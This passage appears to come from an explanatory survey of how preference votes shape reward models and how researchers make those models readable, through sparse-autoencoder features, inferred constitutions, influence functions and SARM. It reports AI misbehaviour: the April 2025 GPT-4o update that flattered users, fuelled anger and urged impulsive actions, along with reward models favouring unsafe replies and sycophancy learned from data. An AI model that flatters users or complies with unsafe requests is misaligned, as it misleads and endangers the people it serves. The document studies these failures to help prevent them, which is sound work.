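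**Finding the differences.** A language model turns each reply into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one reply's embedding from the other's gives a list e of the differences between them, which nobody can read. A *sparse autoencoder* re-expresses this list as a few active features out of a larger set. Leaving out some details, it computes:

$$z = \text{keep strongest}(W_1 e), \qquad \hat{e} = W_2 z$$

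Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and training adjusts them so that ê is as close to e as possible. The list z has 32 features, but only about four may be non-zero for a typical pair. Because of this limit, each feature has to represent a difference that turns up in many pairs, and people can often name such differences. If one feature represents emojis, a value of +2 means the first reply has more of them and −2 means the second does.

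The autoencoder's input at this stage does not include the votes. Its features describe how the paired replies differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. If every pair contained two secular answers or two religious ones, we couldn't tell from the votes which kind people prefer. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked contributors to start conversations about values, but PRISM took its replies from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four deliberately varied replies. PRISM's pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all, while Community Alignment's differ more in content. The replies therefore limited which preferences contributors to each dataset could express, whatever they believed.

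To describe each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of replies in which the feature has a high value and writes a short description of the difference, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs and judges which reply fits it better, or whether neither does. The correlation between these answers and the feature's real values measures how faithful the description is. The researchers keep the best description for each feature, and discard the feature if that description's correlation is not statistically significant.

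On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. Without the autoencoder, applying the same procedure to single numbers from the embeddings gave about 13. But the average correlation for the autoencoder's features was only 0.33, so a description may capture only part of what makes a feature active. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that short descriptions are incomplete and treat them as a starting point for reading the examples.

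The number of features is also a judgement call. Raising it from 32 to 128 on Community Alignment increased the number of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72 but did not improve predictions of the votes. On HH-RLHF, the descriptions stayed similar when the random seed or the embedding model changed. That is encouraging, given how unstable the labels for the personalised reward models were, but the published comparison shows only five matched pairs for each change.

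**Linking them to the votes.** For each feature j, a logistic regression estimates how the chance of winning depends on the feature's value:

$$P(\text{first reply wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and ℓ is the difference in word count. Voters often favour longer replies, and longer replies contain more lists, examples and headings. Without the length term, the coefficient for headings could include the effect of length. Other features can still cause the same problem, so β_j shows a correlation and doesn't prove that voters cared about the feature. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn to reward a feature whether or not voters cared about it.

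### How much the features miss

To measure what this readable summary leaves out, the researchers used all the features together to predict the votes. They compared these predictions with those from a reward model they trained from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, and from a regression on the raw embeddings. The table gives each method's AUC, and the last column gives the features' improvement over chance (0.5) as a share of the reward model's improvement.

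| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | Features | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, and the Reddit data treat the more upvoted of two comments as the winner. The 67% that Movva and colleagues report is the average of the five percentages above it. Calculating from the mean AUCs gives a slightly lower figure:

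$$\frac{0.672 - 0.5}{0.766 - 0.5} \approx 65\%$$

The datasets vary widely around either average. On LMArena, a few features do nearly as well as the black box, so they probably cover most of what a reward model could learn from those votes. On HH-RLHF, the features miss 70% of the improvement, so a developer who relied on them could overlook a lot.

Readability accounts for only part of the gap, since on average about two-thirds of the loss occurs between the reward model and the embeddings, before the sparse autoencoder is involved. The reward model takes both the question and the replies as input and can be trained for the task, while the embeddings are fixed and here cover only the replies. Better embeddings might therefore close much of the gap without making the summary harder to read. The summary isn't fully readable now, because a person can follow the regression but not how a feature's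 value is computed from an embedding.

The comparison also leaves out conversations that weren't in English, and questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Movva and colleagues removed these questions because correctness may decide the votes and an embedding is unlikely to capture it. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a reward model learns from programmers' votes on code.

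### What the votes rewarded

Contributors across the datasets generally preferred direct answers to the question, and they preferred headings and lists to plain paragraphs. To compare the datasets on other points, Movva and colleagues had a language model check the same set of features in 10,000 pairs from each.

Many preferences conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a reply's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's disliked it. Reddit users favoured replies that took a critical stance, while contributors to Community Alignment did not. Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, where the source of each vote is another piece of hidden context. Two strong and opposite preferences about jokes could cancel out, leaving a reward model indifferent to jokes everywhere.

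On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points with length held constant. Avoiding sexual descriptions lowered it by 14 points. Where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the reply that complied. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points.

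A strong correlation can still be misleading. On Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points. The contributors seem to have been rejecting irrelevant advice, not environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. For example, one user who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got a reply about renting clothes and buying second-hand, and instead chose a reply about the clothes themselves. A reward model trained on these votes might nevertheless penalise sustainability when someone asks about it.

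### Reversing a thousand votes

Once a feature has a name, a developer can find the votes behind it. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature, swapped the winner and loser in each pair, and trained a reward model on the altered data. They tested the model on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, where guessing is right 25% of the time.

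With the original votes, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, so it was systematically choosing unsafe replies. After the researchers reversed 1,000 votes, it was right on 46.2%, which is still less than half. The paper describes this difference of about 37 percentage points as a 37% safety gain. The model's scores on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

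The same change affected LMArena's public ranking of chatbots. Of the 30 chatbots examined, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Reversing votes is a useful way to repair a dataset, and far more selective than discarding it. But it also records 1,000 people as having chosen the reply they rejected. Most readers will probably agree with reversing votes on the most toxic examples, but the same tool could reverse votes about politics or tone, and contributors would have no way of knowing. A developer who uses it could at least publish the feature's description and the number of votes reversed.

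### Do contributors recognise the features?

Some contributors to Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a reply, but WIMHF did not use these comments. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs with comments and used GPT-5 to check whether any of each pair's roughly four active features matched the comment. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of the comments, compared with 33.3% when it was given four randomly chosen inactive features instead.

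The difference is clear, but the test is lenient. GPT-5 had instructions to ignore direction, so the feature "does not discuss AI" would match a comment from someone who loved the discussion of AI. A match therefore shows that the feature and the comment are about the same subject, but not that WIMHF got the person's preference right. The random features also matched a third of the time, which suggests that many of the descriptions are broad. And people aren't always accurate about their own reasons, so even a perfect match would be better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful.

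The team also asked three outside machine-learning researchers, but not the voters, to rate 47 features that predicted votes. The typical rating was "interpretable" for all 47 and "helpful" for 41.

### One set of features, many voters

Community Alignment records which contributor cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate weight for each person. They assumed that the weights for a feature are normally distributed across people and used the standard deviation to measure how much people differ.

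Contributors disagreed most about whether replies should use paragraphs or lists. The weight on paragraphs averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across contributors. For the average contributor, an increase of one standard deviation in this feature multiplies the odds of choosing a reply by e^(−0.37), or about 0.69, which lowers an even chance to 41%. For someone whose weight is one standard deviation above the average, the effect is slightly positive. The researchers estimate that 18% of contributors prefer paragraphs, a preference that is lost when one model serves everyone.

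They then learned a personal weight for this feature alone and kept the other weights the same for everyone. With 16 conversations from a person, the AUC for that person's other votes rose by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant improvement. Earlier work with unnamed dimensions found almost no benefit from personal weights on the same dataset, so personal tastes there may be real but weak, or concentrated in a few matters such as formatting.

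Because the features have names, a user could correct a wrong weight. A developer could also personalise formatting but not political content, since personalising political content might trap users in an echo chamber. Movva and colleagues concede that black-box methods might predict each person's votes better.

In WIMHF, the readable features are outside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, so that the autoencoder's features contribute directly to the score.

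### Compressing votes into written principles

*Constitutional AI* is a method in which a language model judges replies by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the votes to a constitution that could have produced them. They look for the list c of at most n principles that maximises

$$\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big)$$

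where p_o are the original votes and p_M(c) are the choices that a language model M makes when it follows the list.

A language model reads one vote at a time and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. For every pair of replies, the language model then marks each remaining principle as favouring one reply or as irrelevant. If a principle is relevant to 40 of 65 pairs, and picks the real winner in 28 and the loser in 12, its net score is 28 − 12 = 16. The procedure discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. The remaining principles with the highest net scores make up the constitution.

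Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on votes they made up from known principles, including a preference for cats over dogs, and it often recovered something close to those principles. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each with votes from four people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched the human majority about as well with a constitution as without one. This is weak evidence that the principles explain the votes, because GPT-4o's choices already matched most of the voters' preferences without guidance.

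They therefore reversed all the votes. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed votes without guidance, and with 66% when given a constitution derived from other reversed votes. On the full dataset, the figures were 34% and 61%. The constitution clearly contained information about the votes, but reversing the unguided model's choices would have matched about 73% of the votes in the first test and 66% on the full dataset. A single instruction to choose the worse reply might therefore have described these votes better than the list of principles did.

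How well a constitution works also depends on its reader. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the principles for the reversed votes, although Anthropic's Claude models could use the same principles fairly well. A contributor might understand a principle differently from any of these models, so writing it in plain English doesn't guarantee that everyone will apply it the same way.

Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, compared the two methods using ten WIMHF features and ten principles for each of five datasets. When they tested each method separately, 43 of the 50 features had a statistically significant link to the votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. With both sets in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant. The principles did not include the dislike of refusals on LMArena and tended to be more general, such as answering the question directly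 and with specifics. On one safety dataset, however, 8 principles and 4 features were significant in the joint test, and the team suggests that the methods may complement each other.

Contributors can read all of a constitution, object to a line and see what happens when a model follows the edited version. But Findeis and colleagues call it a "lossy" summary, and other lists of principles might fit the votes equally well. In the AlpacaEval experiment, they also reduced the four people's votes on each pair to a majority before extracting any principles, so the constitution would omit anything that only one person in four consistently wanted.

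## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025, and tracing behaviour to feedback

When a chatbot develops an unwanted behaviour, its developers have to trace it back to the feedback that may have caused it. OpenAI had to do this in public in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

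OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted in April 2025, described ChatGPT's replies as overly supportive but disingenuous. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, added that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### What changed in the update

OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model and then uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

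The April update changed several things about ChatGPT, including its use of user feedback, its memory and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Neither post gives the weights of the signals, but invented numbers show how an extra signal can change the result. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, the frank reply wins. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the totals are:

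$$\text{frank: } 0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

This can happen even if every user rates sensibly. Suppose 80% of the ratings for frank replies are thumbs-up, compared with 85% for equally accurate but slightly more agreeable replies. If the score is the log odds of a thumbs-up, the agreeable reply scores about 0.35 higher. Suppose also that the model starts out equally likely to give either reply. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training on that score alone could make the agreeable reply e^0.35, or about 1.4, times as likely as the frank one. If the developer pushed ten times as hard for high scores, it would become e^3.5, or about 33, times as likely.

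### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while.

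OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. This was a poor check on the new reward signal, because the measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up will probably get more of them in a trial, whether by being more useful or by flattering people.

Finally, experienced staff talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The test results were good, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, despite the unease of a few experts. It later said this was "the wrong call".

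The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

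### What OpenAI knew about the cause

The second post is much firmer about what happened than about why.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI made it |
|---|---|
| The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic | As fact |
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs ratings | As fact |
| Several changes combined to cause the problem | "Early assessment": each "may have played a part" |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
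| Users' ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made it worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Restoring the old version brought back more balanced replies, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't show which one mattered. OpenAI had tested the changes individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Those trials didn't include a test for sycophancy, so they couldn't show how each change affected it. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two models, and neither post reports such a comparison.

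OpenAI was less cautious in the first post, saying that it had caused the flattery by focusing too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as part of how it teaches its models in general, whereas in the second post it presented the reward signal as new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the second post to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings as a reward before. He called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

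There is also evidence that votes are often not the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models. It was already well established after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and on most benchmarks the preference stage often had little or no further effect. The paper concludes that developers' choices of training data may matter more than people's preferences. The thumbs ratings could still have contributed in OpenAI's case, because the newer version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the earlier one. But they may have strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had.

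### What a user could find out

When the update came out, a user who had pressed thumbs-up could learn almost nothing about how their rating had affected the model. OpenAI hadn't announced the update and later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. After OpenAI's second post, the user could learn that ratings like theirs had been used as a reward in training and had probably encouraged flattery.

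ChatGPT users still couldn't find out whether OpenAI had used their own ratings, how much the signal counted, or what the model had learned from a thumbs-up for an answer that was both correct and kind. They have no equivalent to Community Notes' public code, which contributors can rerun without their own ratings.

### Estimating the effect of one vote

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of a single training example without the expense of retraining the model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. They ask what would happen to a small set of trusted comparisons if one contributor's vote counted for slightly more:

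$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell(d_i)$$

Here d_i is the vote and ℓ(d_i) is its loss. The last factor measures how that loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. H measures how sharply the whole training loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move. The first factor measures how that movement would affect L_val, the loss on the trusted comparisons. A positive result means the vote makes the model worse on those comparisons.

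In a simple example, a reward model has one parameter, the credit it gives a reply for agreeing with the user. In the trusted comparisons, people chose accurate replies over flattering ones, so the loss on those comparisons rises by 2 for each unit of credit. One contributor chose a flattering reply, so the loss on that vote falls by 0.5 per unit. If the curvature is 4, that vote's influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.5) = 0.25.

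In a dataset of 15,000 votes, each vote has a weight of 1/15,000, so removing this one would lower the trusted loss by less than 0.00002. Removing 3,000 votes like it would lower the loss by about 0.05. Small effects from many votes can therefore add up. However, the formula describes tiny changes and is less reliable for large ones. It also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of large networks.

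Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They reversed 4.17% of the votes, about 625, so that the more sycophantic reply won. They then trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B, an open language model. The calculation requires a list of 42 million numbers for each vote, which they compressed to about 65,000. They used 171 comparisons in which the chosen reply was helpful and objective as the trusted set.

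Influence functions were better at finding the reversed votes than any of the alternatives, including GPT-4o and several methods for detecting unusual data. When the team applied the method to the original votes, human annotators judged that 47 of 100 flagged votes were mislabelled. Deleting every flagged vote would therefore also have removed many that the annotators didn't consider wrong.

The reversed votes are easier to identify than the votes in OpenAI's case. An algorithm changed them to favour the more sycophantic reply regardless of its quality, whereas ChatGPT's users may have had good reasons for their ratings.

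Min and colleagues also simulated a way to give contributors feedback on their own votes. An expert, Alice, provides the trusted comparisons, and the influence scores help a less skilled contributor, Bob, adjust how he judges replies. This is one of the few uses of these methods meant to help the contributor, but it teaches Bob to agree with Alice, so it is useful only if she is right.

### Explaining a bad reply by similar votes

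Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start from a single unsatisfactory reply. A reward model usually turns a reply into a list of features and then calculates a weighted sum of them. For each vote in the training data, the method subtracts the rejected reply's features from the chosen reply's. It then looks for a small set of votes whose differences average out to the features of the bad reply:

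$$\phi(\text{bad reply}) = \sum_i \omega_i \big[\phi(\text{chosen}_i) - \phi(\text{rejected}_i)\big], \qquad \omega_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

Suppose the features are warmth and detail, and the bad reply has 0.7 and 0.4. One vote has differences of 1 and 0, and another has 0.4 and 0.8. Their equal-weight average is 0.7 and 0.4, so these two votes are the explanation. The algorithm ranks all votes by their distance from the bad reply and adds the nearest ones until some average of them matches it. If no average of the whole dataset matches, the algorithm first replaces the reply's features with the closest ones that an average can match.

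In one example, a user wants to look professional for a job interview at a coffee shop, and the chatbot suggests leggings and a cropped sweater. One of the votes the method identified came from a conversation about comfortable casual trousers for girls, where the contributor preferred a reply that recommended leggings. The choice was reasonable for that question, but the model apparently applied it to an interview.

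Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the effect of such votes. They trained small chatbots, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chatbots answered 500 prompts the team had set aside, and 24–29% of the answers fell below a quality threshold. The team used the method to trace these answers to about 2% of the votes used to train the reward model. They reversed the training steps for those votes and trained each chatbot further with the altered reward model.

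With GPT-4 as the judge, the original chatbots' replies beat those of the versions without reinforcement learning 67–71% of the time. After the correction, this rose to 73–80%. On the prompts with unsatisfactory answers, the corrected chatbots beat the originals 73–81% of the time.

The team takes this improvement as evidence that the explanations are faithful, but the evidence is fairly weak. They didn't compare the result with unlearning a random 2% of the votes, and the extra training on prompts that had gone badly might have helped anyway. The matching step also has a theoretical weakness. Adding the same amount to every reply's features wouldn't change the reward model's preferences, because the differences between replies would stay the same. But it would change the bad reply's own features, so the method could attribute that reply to different votes.

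A further test showed the risk of removing votes. In the main experiment, training penalised the chatbot for changing its behaviour on prompts it had already answered well. Without that penalty, the corrected chatbots did even better on the bad prompts, but they won only 32–46% of comparisons with the originals over all 500 prompts, compared with 69–75% with the penalty. Some of the damage may come from training too hard on a few prompts. Liu and colleagues also note that a vote that misleads the model on one prompt may help it on others.

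### Predicting what a dataset will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before training, which unwanted behaviours a model would learn from preference data. Like WIMHF, their method uses sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones. But they also train a model on the data and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

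They grouped related features into clusters and analysed the data in two ways. The first starts with a cluster of reply features, such as refusals, and finds where in the dataset the choices most favour or penalise it. The second starts with a type of prompt and looks for features that the choices favour more on those prompts than on others. For example, if agreement with the user is 0.30 higher in chosen replies than in rejected ones on speculative physics questions, but only 0.02 higher on other questions, the difference is 0.28. A large difference suggests that the model may learn to agree with users about physics in particular.

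The data came from Dolci, an open preference dataset, and the main model was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the choices without first building a separate reward model. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9) when the analysis started from reply features, and 58% when it started from prompts. Many prompt clusters each made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to have a noticeable effect. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the predictions might be less accurate for other users' questions.

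The analysis found that some of the choices rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer such requests. It also found a small group of physics questions where the choices favoured sycophantic replies. For instance, the trained model was more likely to accept a user's speculative premise than to correct it.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried several ways to stop the model from learning such habits. The simplest to write down is reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty for the unwanted feature:

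$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here s measures how strongly a reply shows the feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Changing the sign of λ rewards the feature instead. Used this way, reward shaping made models of different sizes refuse more harmful requests, and it could easily make a model more playful. Sycophancy was harder to change. The best method reduced sycophancy about physics on average, but the result wasn't statistically significant. On general tests, reward shaping only returned sycophancy to roughly its level before DPO, and stronger penalties lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks.

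The researchers think the dataset contained too few clearly sycophantic replies outside physics for the method to work with. The model was already highly sycophantic before the preference stage, as one would expect from *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Part of Dolci records a GPT model's choices rather than people's, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), so these results aren't a direct test on a crowd's votes.

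That paper also reports that models can become sycophantic from preference data that looks neutral, because the trait passes from the models that wrote the replies. Reading the data might not reveal this. The paper recommends taking the chosen and rejected replies from models that are about equally sycophantic. Its experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of test, a conversation of several turns about factual multiple-choice questions. If the same thing happens in larger models, blaming the contributors would be a mistake, since a model could become sycophantic even if none of them preferred flattery.

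### A habit that OpenAI did trace

OpenAI later traced a less harmful habit to its source. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a playful personality that ChatGPT users could select.

Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Staff then compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same training tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward signal gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

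During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in those with them. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from one setting to the other. Developers can then reinforce such a habit by reusing the model's own responses as training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training data with creature words.

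This is better evidence than OpenAI offered in 2025, because staff checked directly what the suspected signal rewarded. But the goblin case was easier, because software can count the word "goblin", whereas someone has to judge whether praise is deserved. Even so, OpenAI first measured the increase in November 2025 and didn't find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had started training. The post doesn't describe the Nerdy signal as coming from users' ratings, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could trace a habit to particular contributors.

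### Could these methods have caught the flattery before release?

Influence functions would probably not have helped as an early warning. They need trusted examples of the worrying behaviour, and anyone who had collected 171 such examples for flattery could simply have tested the new model on similar prompts. After a failed test, influence functions might have helped find the ratings responsible.

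The example-based method could have started from the conversations that made the expert testers uneasy. It would have needed some changes, because it works with pairs of replies and a thumbs rating covers only one reply. It might then have returned thumbs-up ratings for warm answers to people who needed support. Each rating would have looked reasonable, as the vote for leggings did, and the testers would have had to notice what the answers had in common.

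The approach in *Anatomy of Post-Training* had the best chance of catching the flattery, because nobody has to suspect it in advance. It might have shown that praise and agreement were more common in replies with a thumbs-up than in those with a thumbs-down. Someone would still have had to recognise a small preference for supportive replies as a danger. If OpenAI is right that the update weakened its main reward signal, an analysis of the ratings alone would also have missed the part of the problem that came from how the signals were weighted.

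Outside researchers can't test any of this without ChatGPT's ratings. OpenAI could have checked more directly by comparing versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, but that would have measured only the ratings' combined effect, without tracing any rating to a user.

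## Reward models built to be read, and contributors who edit them

OpenAI learned what some of its reward signals had encouraged only after its models' behaviour had changed. If people could read the reward model itself, developers could check what it encourages earlier, and contributors could see whether it reflects what they meant. Researchers have proposed several designs that make part of the reward calculation readable, though which part varies between designs.

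### Trees and named attributes

By 2024, researchers had tried learning rewards with a *differentiable decision tree*. An ordinary tree sends each case left or right at a fork, while a differentiable one gives each direction a probability, so developers can train it on people's choices by making small adjustments, as they would with a neural network. The reward is the average of the values at the ends of the branches, weighted by the probability of reaching each end.

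Suppose a delivery robot's tree has a single fork, for whether a pedestrian is close. The value is −1 if so and +1 if not. If the tree gives a 90% chance that one is close, the reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. A person can check every step, but only because people already know what "a pedestrian is close" means. A chatbot's reply is just text and doesn't come with measurements like that.

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, belongs to a family of models that estimate how a person would rate a reply on named attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and then add up the estimates using weights. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.2 for verbosity. A reply rated 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity gets 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6, and a reply rated 3 and 1 gets 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2. A contributor can see that the first reply scored higher because of its helpfulness, despite its verbosity,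 but not why the model rated its helpfulness 4.

Training a model like this requires people to rate each attribute separately, not just choose between two replies. These ratings cost more to collect and give people more to disagree about. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* raises both objections and proposes a design, called SARM, that needs only ordinary preference data.

### A score made of features

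SARM builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model and scores a reply y to a prompt x with a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, z_i$$

Here z_i is how strongly feature i is active at the end of the reply, and w_i is that feature's weight.

The team first trained the autoencoder on about 50 million passages of web text, using the internal state of a Llama language model at the end of each sentence. They took this state from halfway through the network and discarded the later layers. Then they froze the autoencoder and trained the earlier layers and the weights on a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, they used GPT-4o to describe what passages that activated each feature had in common.

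The largest version has about 65,000 features, at most 192 of which are active for any one reply. The team gives the weights of four of them:

| GPT-4o's description | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |

Suppose two replies both activate the calculation feature at 100, and one also activates the harmful-advice feature at 200. Ignoring all other features, the harmless reply scores 0.080 and the harmful one scores 0.080 − 0.175 = −0.095. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the harmless reply has a 54% chance of being preferred. If a developer triples the weight on harmful advice, the harmful reply's score falls to −0.446 and the harmless reply's chance rises to 63%. The harmless reply's score doesn't change, because it doesn't activate the edited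 feature.

The SARM team tried a similar edit. They found the feature most closely associated with safe replies and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred replies to safety questions rose clearly, while scores for all other replies hardly moved. But those other replies included both the unsafe replies to the same questions and all the replies on other subjects, so a change in the unsafe replies could be hard to see. The test also compared the overall spread of scores, which doesn't show how often the edited model would score the safe reply above the unsafe one.

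How well an edit like this works depends on how accurately the feature is described. The "ethical considerations" feature also activated on a polite closing line that invited the user to ask more questions, so someone who raised its weight to encourage ethical replies might also encourage polite sign-offs. Another feature, "derogatory and offensive", activated on a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar.

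### How SARM compares with ordinary reward models

The SARM team tested their models on RewardBench 2 and took the other models' scores from its public leaderboard.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| SARM-4B with an untrained layer instead of the autoencoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
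| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |

SARM-4B had the highest score in the comparison, so a reward model with a readable last step can perform well. However, the score is an average over six categories, and more than two-thirds of SARM-4B's lead over Skywork-Llama-8B comes from the category for questions with several equally good answers. SARM-4B scored slightly lower than the Skywork model on safety (91.3 against 94.2) and factual accuracy (68.5 against 69.7).

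The table also can't show how much making the model readable lowered its score. Measuring that would require an ordinary reward model built from the same half of the same network and trained on the same votes, with no autoencoder. The version with an untrained layer is the closest comparison, and SARM-4B beat it by 5.2 points. But a random layer might lower a model's score, so an ordinary reward model of that size could score above 68.4.

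These scores are from 2025. Skywork has since released a second generation of reward models, and the comparison doesn't show how SARM would rank among the best models of 2026.

### What stays opaque

A reader of SARM can follow the final sum but not how the network computes each z_i, which takes half of a large language model (about 4 billion parameters in SARM-4B). A contributor might learn that a reply lost points for "harmful advice" but not why the network classified it that way.

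Those layers also change during reward training, while the autoencoder stays fixed. Training could therefore make them activate a well-rewarded feature for replies that have little to do with its original meaning. The team reduced this risk by writing the descriptions after training, but the descriptions depend on one dataset of replies, and many features were active too rarely to describe.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead left the language model and its features unchanged. From a small preference dataset, they picked the 128 features active more often in preferred replies and the 128 active more often in rejected ones. For each new reply, they measured how far the model's internal state pointed in the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small neural network turned the measurements into a score.

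SparseRM trained less than 1% as many parameters as ordinary reward models, on about 1,000 examples per task. With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, it was the most accurate method tested on truthfulness and beat most of the others on safety. Its features can't drift, but its last step is harder to read than SARM's. That step is a neural network, which can make one feature's effect depend on all the others, so a person can list the features that go into the score but can't look up a fixed weight for each.

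### The case against sparse-autoencoder features

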